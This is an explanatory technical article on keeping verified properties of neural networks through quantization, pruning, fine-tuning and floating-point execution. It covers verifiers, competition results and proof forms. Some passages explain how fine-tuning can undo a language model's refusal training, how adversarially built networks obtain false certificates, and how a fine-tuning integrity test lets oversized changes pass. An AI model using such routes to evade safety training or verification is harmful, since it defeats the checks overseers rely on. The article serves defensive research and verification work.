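# Keeping verified properties of neural networks through quantization, pruning and fine-tuning

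## What a verified property is and how deployed models change

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained neural network can output. One of its standard subjects is a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course. Testing such networks on a finite list of cases leaves the cases in between unchecked. A proof applies to one fixed set of weights, but deployed models seldom keep the weights they had when training ended. Engineers round the weights to save memory, delete some of them, train them further on new data, or average them with the weights of another model. Each of these steps produces a different function, and a proof about the old function does not automatically hold for the new one.

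### The statement to be proved

A network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ is the list of weights. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its label for x is the class with the highest score. The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state it for an input x\*, a distance ε and the set of all inputs within that distance:

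D(x\*) = {x : ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε}

If y is the label of x\*, local robustness is the claim that

f(x; θ)_y − f(x; θ)_i ≥ 0 for every x in D(x\*) and every class i.

Distance here usually means the largest change to any single coordinate. With ε = 2/255, all the pixels of an image may change at once, each by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Other verified properties also consist of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For instance, when sensor readings lie within given ranges, the estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life must stay within a given range too.

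A verifier is an algorithm that takes the network and the claim and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if the claim holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the claim holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for a label-changing input and returns true when it finds none is complete, because no such input exists when the claim is true. But it also returns true when such an input exists and the search misses it.

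A verifier whose method is sound on paper can also give wrong answers if its code has bugs. The yearly verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fourth-placed tool still gave 94 answers that were incorrect or came without a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one.

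### Three ways to get a guarantee

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer. For example, suppose a neuron with two inputs computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, it outputs 0.5. If each input can vary by 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest z is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, at the low end of x₁ and the high end of x₂. The largest is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, at the opposite ends. These two sums prove that the output lies in [0.2, 0.8] for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

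The bounds start to loosen in the next layer. If that layer subtracts an exact copy of this neuron from it, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent and returns [−0.6, 0.6]. This looseness builds up with depth. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a property that holds for an enclosure of all possible outputs must hold for the network. The bounds therefore remain safe to rely on, but they may be too wide to prove anything. Tighter methods replace plain intervals with linear formulas or zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that keep track of shared inputs, but these methods require more computation.

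Exact search removes the slack. A ReLU neuron has two regimes, on and off, and once every neuron's regime is fixed, the network is a linear function whose worst case is easy to find. Constraint solvers encode the regimes as logical or whole-number variables and search for an input in D(x\*) that changes the label. If they exhaust the combinations without finding one, the claim is proved. The number of combinations can double with every neuron, and the problem is NP-complete. Branch and bound makes the search more manageable by starting with a bound that is quick to compute. If that bound doesn't prove the claim, the verifier picks a neuron whose regime is still undecided, splits the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half, bounds each half again and discards any half where the claim is proved. The neuron with range [0.2, 0.8] never needs a split because it is always on. The search reaches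 a verdict if it has unlimited time, but with a time limit it often stops at "unknown".

Randomized smoothing leaves the inside of the network alone. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved its tight form in 2019, build a new classifier g out of f: to label x, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to it many times, run f on each noisy copy and take the most frequent label. Let p, which must exceed one half, be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. Then g keeps the label for every input within Euclidean distance

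R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving x by a distance d can lower the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, and this stays above one half exactly as long as d is smaller than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Two reservations come with the method. The guarantee belongs to g, so anyone who deploys f without the noise does not have it. And p is only an estimate from samples, which means that the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, say 99.9 percent, and not with certainty.

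### How large a network these methods can handle

The 2026 competition shows fairly well what bound propagation and exact search can do. The winner in both tracks, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool also came first the year before. The table gives the tool's 2026 results on six of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list. An instance is one network with one claim and a time limit, typically a minute or two.

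| Networks | Weights | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign networks with mostly ±1 weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Residual networks, 100 image classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Residual network, 200 image classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
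| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 claims let only a single pixel vary, while the transformers, which are two thousand times smaller, contain attention layers that are much harder to bound than ReLU neurons. The transformer and residual-network benchmarks leave out inputs that a simple bound can already settle, so the shares understate what the tool would do on ordinary test images. Another entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances. That figure is hard to assess because the benchmark leaves out most inputs with known counterexamples, and its proposers caution that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

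Randomized smoothing has no comparable limit, because certifying an input only requires running f thousands of times. In 2019, Cohen et al. used it to certify an ImageNet classifier, with a certified accuracy of 49 percent for perturbations with Euclidean norm below 0.5.

Proofs come more easily if training prepares for them. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of error, at the training examples themselves. Adversarial training lowers it at the worst perturbed input that an attack can find, which may not be the worst there is. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole set D. With interval bounds, as Xu and Singh (2025) write it in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, the loss for an example of class y is

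ln(1 + Σ exp(ō_i − o̲_y)), summed over the wrong classes i,

where ō_i is the highest score that class i could reach and o̲_y the lowest that the right class could fall to. The loss becomes small only when the right class at its worst beats every other class at its best. Newer variants apply the formula to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full set. The loss is then no longer a true upper bound, but accuracy improves, and a verifier supplies the actual proof afterwards.

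The usual measure for such networks is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a verifier has proved the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For one certifiably trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues report 83.54 percent standard and 66.04 percent certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. Its counterpart trained for 8/255 has 57.19 percent standard and 35.49 percent certified accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. A wider version of the first network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 percent, but the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33 percent of the inputs, against 6.58 percent for the narrower one. If all the undecided inputs were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 percent and the narrow one 72.62 percent, so the figures do not show which network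 is more robust.

### What happens to a model after training

All these guarantees apply to a particular θ, and deployment changes θ. Some methods change every weight slightly, while others change a few weights a lot and leave the rest alone.

- Number-format conversion, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, moves nearly every weight a little, in proportion to its size. In the common bfloat16 format the relative error is at most about 0.4 percent. The conversion also changes the arithmetic that runs on the weights.
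- Quantization rounds weights, and often the intermediate results too, to a coarse grid. Every weight moves by at most half a grid step, as Xu and Singh note. For weights between −1 and 1 that is about 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.07 with 4 bits.
- Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask of zeros and ones. The weights under a zero move all the way to zero and the rest do not move at all, unless further training follows. Many methods remove the smallest weights first, which keeps the individual moves short; removing whole neurons or filters can take out large ones.
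- Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network to imitate the outputs of the first. The two have no weights in common, so it makes no sense to ask how far a weight has moved.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Every weight on which the models differ moves part of the way towards the other models' values.
- Full fine-tuning may move every weight. Most of the moves are small, but unlike rounding errors they all serve one aim, the new training objective, and their effects add up.
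- Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and adds to some of the weight matrices a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Every entry of the chosen matrix can still change, though only in a coordinated pattern, and the other matrices stay as they were.
- Continued training resembles full fine-tuning over many more steps. Small moves accumulate, and no bound on the total distance is known in advance.

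Even a small change to a network's parameters can break a verified property. If an engineer rounds the constant −0.3 in the neuron above to −0.5, the neuron's output range drops from [0.2, 0.8] to [0, 0.6], and a proof that the output is always positive no longer holds. But when a change is small and bounded, someone can write down the set of possible new weights and try to prove something about it. Rounding always has such a bound, but fine-tuning has one only if the person doing it imposes it.

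### Proved properties and measured ones

People also speak of guarantees for large language models, but they usually mean something weaker. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Refusal is a measured property, because the evidence for it is the share of test prompts that the model declined. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of prompts drawn in the same way. This bound does not apply to an attacker's prompts, which are not drawn that way. Language models also do not reliably respond alike to similar inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), replacing a single word with a synonym changed the next-word prediction of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 21 percent of cases.

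Nobody has proved that a large language model refuses harmful requests. No formula separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so there is no exact property to prove. A verifier that can only query the model must also try every input in the worst case, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Methods that examine the model's internals do not yet solve this problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, on five sample inputs per layer. Ladner and Althoff, who worked with open models of up to about two billion weights, certify one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

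The closest thing to a proof in this area is for a much smaller model. In one competition benchmark, tools try to prove or refute that a classifier with about 4,000 weights recognises a medical query, or a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, in every paraphrase from a given set. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers a box in that 30-dimensional space but not the language model. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662, even though the classifiers had been adversarially trained on those same boxes.

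"Undoing" a guarantee therefore means different things in the two cases. A certificate stops applying as soon as the weights differ from those in the proof, whether or not the property still holds. If it does hold, a new proof can restore the guarantee without changing the model. When fine-tuning undoes refusal, the model answers requests that it used to decline. New tests can detect that loss but can't repair it.

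## Stating what was proved and which changes it must survive

An ordinary certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, run with specific code and in a specific number format. A persistent guarantee still holds after any change to the model within a permitted set. Its strength depends mostly on how large that set is, so anyone who offers such a guarantee has to specify the set.

### Six forms of guarantee

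Let P(θ) stand for the claim that the network with weights θ meets its specification, for instance that it is locally robust at a given image. The weakest form is just

P(θ).

This is what the tools in the yearly competition prove, and it covers no other weights.

A stronger form names a family K of compression methods in advance:

P(c(θ)) for every c in K.

In words, every compressed version in the family has the property. If K consists of rounding to 8, 6 and 4 bits, a verifier can check the three networks one by one. But pruning half the weights of a network with only 100 weights can produce about 10²⁹ versions, which are too many to check individually. When K contains all of them, a proof has to treat them together.

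One can also drop the list and allow every point of a region T in weight space:

P(θ′) for every θ′ in T.

Take again the neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. If each of its three numbers (2, 1 and 0.3) may move by up to r, its lowest possible value is

0.4(2 − r) − 0.3(1 + r) − (0.3 + r) = 0.2 − 1.7r,

so the output stays positive as long as r is below about 0.117. A box that lets every number move by 0.1 is therefore a valid T. Rounding to a grid with steps of 0.2 never leaves this box. Rounding −0.3 to −0.5, which broke the property earlier, is a move of 0.2 and falls outside. It makes no difference how the weights came to be where they are in T, whether through rounding, fine-tuning, a memory error or sabotage.

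Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call T a locally invariant domain if it is connected, contains θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ scores the model on one example (lower is better), and E is the average over the task the model already performs. If φ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 means an accuracy of at least 90 percent. Because the definition only bounds an average, the model can be wrong on up to one input in ten, whereas local robustness must hold for every input it covers.

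The same paper also defines a guarantee for an update procedure. Let M be a procedure, such as fine-tuning, that takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns the change to make. M is a δ-safe update mechanism if

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′.

That is, whatever data the procedure is given, the resulting model still does the old task well enough. This includes data an attacker has put together, and it includes the empty dataset, so the original model must already meet the threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that if a region T is known, any procedure can be made safe by running the update as usual and then moving the result to the nearest point of T.

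The definition covers one update from one starting point, but a second update starts from different weights. With a region T, the weights can change any number of times, as long as each update ends in T. But if each new task adds a property that later updates must preserve, the weights have to stay in the intersection of all the regions so far, which can shrink but never grow.

A guarantee can also apply to networks that do not exist yet. If A is a training process, D its data and s the random choices it makes, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, the claim is

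Pr[P(A(D, s))] ≥ 1 − β.

This means that a network from this process has the property with probability at least 1 − β. The exceptions matter when a developer trains many networks and picks one. With β = 0.01 and 100 runs, one network on average may lack the property, and if lacking it improves the score on the benchmark used to choose, the developer will release that network. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) say that a certificate based on a statistic of the training process must specify whether it holds for every release, on average over releases, or with a stated probability.

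Chance enters a second way when someone estimates E from a sample. For a φ between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives confidence 1 − β if the average score on N held-out examples is at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 examples and β = 0.001, the measured error must be at least 1.9 percentage points below the promised error. Under Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, the required margin can be as large as 15.8 points. Both margins are valid only if the examples are drawn independently from the task and were not used to choose the region being certified.

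The last form sets a price. It is the natural one for a released language model, whose developer can't control what others do with the weights. Let τ(θ; a) be the number of training steps that attack a needs before the model does well on a harmful dataset. The guarantee is

τ(θ; a) ≥ B for every attack a in a named family.

Any attacker in that family who can take fewer than B steps will fail. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak resistance and reserves "strong resistance" for models that no number of steps would make harmful. Its step count excludes any preprocessing, so a certificate about total compute has to account for preprocessing separately. The framework does not cover attackers with enough compute to train a model from scratch. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026)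 reports that no earlier method came with a theoretical guarantee, and the paper's own provable slowdown holds only when nobody is trying to get around it.

These forms are only roughly in order of strength. A region that contains every compressed version in K also covers the family, and if a procedure always ends in T, the proof for T is enough. The probabilistic and budget forms are harder to rank, because the first allows failures and the second measures effort instead of listing weights.

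### What survives every possible change

P can survive every possible change to the weights only if it holds for every network with the same architecture, because an unrestricted change can replace θ with any other weights that fit. P would then have been true before training started, and would also be true of a network trained with the opposite aim, so it wouldn't depend on training.

For the neuron above, "the output is never negative" holds for all weights, since a ReLU cannot output a negative number. "The output is positive" does not, because changing −0.3 to −3 makes the output zero on the whole square. No guarantee that a classifier's labels are correct can hold for all weights either, because setting all the weights of the last layer to zero and giving one class a large constant makes the network assign that class to every input.

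Restricting the form of a change but not its size, for example by allowing any low-rank fine-tuning, can exclude surprisingly little. Let h be the activations that an input x produces just before the last layer, and let e be the vector with a one for class j and zeros elsewhere. Adding c·e·hᵀ to the last weight matrix is a rank-one change. It raises the score of class j at x by c‖h‖² and leaves the other scores at x unchanged, so x gets label j if c is large enough. Increasing a single number, the last layer's bias for class j, can give that label to every input in a bounded set.

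Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove a much more general result. Under mild conditions, low-rank updates can turn a fully connected network f into any smaller network g, provided that the constants may change too and the rank is at least

width of f × (depth of g / depth of f).

If f is 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep, an update of rank 128 is enough to make it match any one-layer network of that width. A transformer can be made to match any other of the same size with updates whose rank is half the embedding size. For an embedding size of 4,096 that is 2,048, far above the rank of 8 in the earlier example, so the theorem does not show that ordinary low-rank fine-tuning can match every network. It also proves only that a suitable update exists, and training might never find it. Still, a limit on rank alone is no reason to believe that a property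 survives.

A persistent guarantee must therefore restrict the changes, hold by construction, or concern something other than the model's behaviour.

Besides using the region, procedure and budget forms, we can restrict changes by accepting only those that come with their own proof. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, define a verification-preserving model update as a mapping that takes a formula with its proof and returns a new formula with a new proof. Their "model" is a control program together with differential equations for its environment, not a set of network weights, but the same idea applies to networks. The old proof need not hold after a change if every permitted change comes with a new proof.

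A guarantee by construction comes from a part of the system that training cannot alter. For example, *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi, 2026) describes a layer that divides a fixed resource among competitors. At every step of training, adding more of one competitor never leaves more of the resource free for the others.

A guarantee about something other than behaviour can concern the update itself. With the method that Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose, a fine-tuner proves that the change Δ to a block of weights obeys one of three limits without revealing the new weights:

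- ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- rank(Δ) ≤ r
- at most k entries of Δ differ from zero

They note that this does not guarantee harmless behaviour. The rank-one change above would pass the rank test. But if someone else has certified every set of weights within distance ε, the two proofs together give a guarantee about the behaviour of weights that the verifier never sees.

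The certified region would need to extend well past the size limit, though. For ε = 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1 percent, the size test checks 28 random combinations of the changes. Shang and colleagues state that any change more than 26 percent over the limit then fails. By direct calculation from their threshold, however, a change 30 percent over the limit would pass about 99 times in 100 if it were spread over many weights. The test would not catch such a change reliably until it was nearly four times the limit.

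### The update that changes nothing

At the opposite extreme, a guarantee can hold completely and still be useless. The procedure M(θ, D′) = 0 never changes the weights, so it is δ-safe for every dataset as long as the original model was acceptable. Likewise, the region that contains only θ is a valid locally invariant domain. Neither definition requires the model to learn the new task, and neither reasonably could, because D′ may be nonsense.

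The budget form has a similar loophole, since a model that produces only noise and that no one can train further resists harmful fine-tuning very well. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* closes it by also requiring the protected model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one. It adds an optional condition that harmless fine-tuning still work in a similar number of steps. So a proof of safety under updates should come with a measurement of what the permitted updates can achieve.

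### Reading a claimed guarantee

A vendor might describe an image classifier as "certified robust at 8/255, then shipped in int8", where int8 is a format that stores numbers as 8-bit integers. The table lists what a complete guarantee would contain and what this one provides.

| Question | A complete answer | The vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights? | A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does | No hash, and the int8 file is not the file in the proof |
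| Which number format? | The format of weights and intermediate results, and the code that runs them | int8 in deployment; apparently another format in the proof |
| Which inputs? | The distance measure, the radius and the examples around which the proof holds | A radius only |
| Which specification? | A formula for the outputs | "Robust", which could mean a correct label or just an unchanged one |
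| Which changes? | A family, a region, a procedure or a budget | None, although the conversion is itself a change |
| Who enforces the restriction? | A person or mechanism that rejects all other changes | Nobody |
| What probability of error? | The size and source of each error probability | Not stated |

The proof may be sound but not cover any model that customers run. Even a certified region in weight space might not be enough, because no choice of weights θ′ can represent the rounding of intermediate results. The vendor has not shown that the int8 model is as robust as the original, though it may well be.

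"Robust at 8/255" also leaves out which images the proofs cover and how distance is measured. For the CIFAR-10 network trained for that distance, the proofs cover only about a third of the test images and none of a customer's own photographs. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A randomized-smoothing certificate with a Euclidean radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, could be described by the same phrase but would be a far weaker result. At 99.9 percent confidence per image, up to ten of 10,000 such certificates could also be wrong on average.

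The simplest fix is to verify the int8 file itself. The vendor could then write (the numbers here are invented): "For 3,400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, our verifier proved that the file with this hash, run in int8 arithmetic by this version of our software, correctly labels every image that differs from the test image by at most 8/255 in each pixel value. The proof is deterministic and does not cover later changes to the weights. Our software refuses to load a file with a different hash."

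## Checking that the proof covers the deployed arithmetic

A certificate can fail even when the weights have not changed. Most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers, but a computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after nearly every operation. The result depends on the number format and the order of the operations, so a network whose weight file has the right hash may still not compute the function in the proof.

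### Same numbers, different sum

Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers. The machine rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, subtracts 2²⁴ and returns 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 digits, the result is 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 for the same reason.

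The result also depends on the order of the operations. If the 32-bit machine computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it returns 1. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Most of a neural network's computation consists of sums with hundreds or thousands of terms, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways.

The software library usually chooses the order of addition for speed on the available hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among its cores differently from an ordinary processor, and a library update can change the split. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, also matters. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the program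 splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

Thinking Machines sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open language model. The temperature was 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token. In exact arithmetic all the answers would have been identical, but the model gave 80 different ones. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City. Both are true, but a rounding difference can change the model's choice in the same way wherever the top tokens are almost equally probable.

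### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network can actually return. Let E be the set of executions that may occur in deployment, with their formats and orders of operations, and let f̂ₑ(x) be the output of execution e. Practical soundness then requires that the lower bound l and the upper bound u satisfy

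l ≤ f̂ₑ(x) ≤ u for every allowed input x and every e in E.

Verifiers also compute in floating point, and the careful ones round every lower bound down and every upper bound up to allow for rounding error. This makes them theoretically sound, but it isn't enough, as the sum above shows. A deployed program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32 bits can return 0, although the exact answer is 1.

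| How the verifier computes the sum | Its bounds | Exact value 1 inside? | Deployed value 0 inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, left to right | [0, 2] | Yes | Yes |
| 32 bits, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first | [1, 1] | Yes | No |
| 64 bits, left to right | [1, 1] | Yes | No |

All three calculations are theoretically sound, but only the one that follows the deployed program step by step, in the same number format, gives bounds that contain the program's answer. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it tightens the bounds on a number that the program never returns.

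Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. They also argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute, which is plausible because a verifier might have to cover many orders of addition.

Researchers tested existing verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of the operations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one such network classifies 98.11 percent of the images correctly in one precision and 0.11 percent in another. Random guessing would get about 10 percent right, so the lower figure reflects deliberate design rather than noise. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested was practically sound.

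A single false proof shows that a verifier is not practically sound, and an adversary constructed these networks to produce one. The result should worry anyone who certifies weights from a source they don't trust, but it doesn't measure how often proofs fail for networks trained in good faith.

### How large the gap is for ordinary networks

The best evidence on ordinary networks concerns Lipschitz certification, a fast method that rests on one inequality. Let m be the margin at x, the difference between the score of the winning class and that of a competitor. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If

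m > L · ε

for every competing class, the label cannot change within Euclidean distance ε of x. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, for instance, a margin above 0.6 is enough. L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, so most certified inputs have room to spare, and one might hope that this room absorbs the rounding errors.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this hope on a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been formally verified. The three networks run in 32-bit arithmetic and classify MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. An automated attack on every certified test image found no image within the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 that received a different label. The attack could have missed one, so this is not a proof.

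False certificates exist for all three networks. Murray found them by looking for inputs right at the boundary between two classes, at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Changing a single pixel by one brightness step moves the input by about 0.004, some two thousand times the largest of these distances. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the distances range from about 0.0004 to 0.009, and the largest is more than two brightness steps.

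Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, by about six orders of magnitude in the MNIST network, while barely changing the function each network computes in exact arithmetic. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the attack found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. The altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 refuted certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. All three counts of refuted certificates are lower bounds. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not check rounding.

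For an ordinary 32-bit network and a cautious certifier, the gap seems negligible at the radii people care about. This doesn't hold for complete verifiers, which leave no margin and will certify an input that is only just robust. As Murray notes, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that complete verifiers can issue false certificates at much larger radii, where the perturbations matter in practice.

Large language models have no proofs to invalidate, but their measured behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example from production. Claude models compute next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but on Google's TPUs the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program then gave different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token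 from consideration.

Engineers noticed the dropped token in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025 they deployed what they took to be a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug. This bug sometimes made a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back for that model on September 4. Its evaluations had not detected the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

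The complaints were about the quality of answers rather than safety, and the compiler bug was not a rounding error. Still, a test of the same weights on another chip or at another batch size could have missed the bug.

### Fixing the execution and verifying that

One option, which Szász and colleagues discuss, is to make the deployment deterministic and verify exactly what runs. If the format and the order of operations never vary, E contains a single execution, and a verifier that follows it step by step with outward rounding is practically sound (the first row of the table above). This is difficult because the verifier has to reproduce the deployed code's order of operations, including how a GPU splits its sums.

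Thinking Machines made a language model's execution independent of batch size, but did not verify anything about its answers. They rewrote the basic routines to always add numbers in the same order. Matrix multiplications use one configuration for all batch sizes, which makes them about 20 percent slower than with the standard library. In the attention layers, where sums grow with the length of the text, the program splits each sum into pieces of fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces. For example, it splits a sum over 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many tokens the machine processes at once.

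With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the routines were slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware and software, because another GPU or library version may add numbers in a different order. The certificate must therefore name the hardware and the software. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, so even if someone could verify a model of that size, Anthropic would need at least three certificates.

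### Adding the rounding error to the bound

Murray takes the opposite approach and allows for the worst rounding error that could occur. Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant L and separately bounds how far the computed outputs can stray from the exact ones. Choosing a larger L would not work, because two arbitrarily close inputs can round in opposite directions and give outputs that differ by a fixed amount, which no Lipschitz constant permits.

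The starting point is a classical result about sums of n products. If u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, the error of the whole sum is at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, or roughly n · u while n · u is small,

times the sum of the products' absolute values. (A tiny extra term covers numbers close to zero.) In 32-bit arithmetic u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the factor is about 0.00005. The classical bound holds for any order of addition, so the certifier does not need to know how a library splits its sums.

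The error then travels through the network. Let D_ℓ be the largest possible distance between the computed and the exact activations after layer ℓ, for any input within ε of x. It obeys

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ, with D₀ = 0.

Here α_ℓ is the most that the layer can magnify an error it receives, and β_ℓ is the new rounding error made in the layer itself. The certifier also checks that no intermediate number can exceed the largest that the format can hold, because the error formula fails after an overflow. At the last layer, it turns the accumulated error into limits on the margin. The new test is

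m̂ − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m̂ is the margin that the deployed network computes at x, E₁ limits the rounding error in that margin and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. In the example with L = 2 and ε = 0.3, an input with a computed margin of 0.65 passes only if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.05.

The certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples refute. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not verified. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the share of test images with a certificate fell from 95.74 to 95.50 percent on MNIST, from 83.65 to 82.16 percent on Fashion MNIST and from 46.12 to 18.90 percent on CIFAR-10. The test took about a millisecond per image.

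Part of the lost certified accuracy can be recovered if there is time before deployment to run the network again in 64 bits. Comparing the two runs gives the actual rounding error at x almost exactly, and this measurement can replace the worst case in E₁. E₂ has to remain a worst case because it covers infinitely many inputs. With the measured error in E₁, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.57 percent, against 35.95 percent under exact arithmetic. In Murray's revised version, which has an improved certifier and more datasets, the loss is again small on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the measurement now recovers most of it.

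The method fails at low precision. In the March version, it certified no test images in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray left out bfloat16 because n · u is too large. With u at about 0.004 and n at 784, the number of pixels, it is already about 3, so the permitted error is larger than the numbers themselves. The method also assumes that the machine rounds the result of each operation to the nearest available number, which specialised chips may not do. No allowance for rounding covers a compiler bug like the one at Anthropic, where the result was not a rounded version of the right answer.

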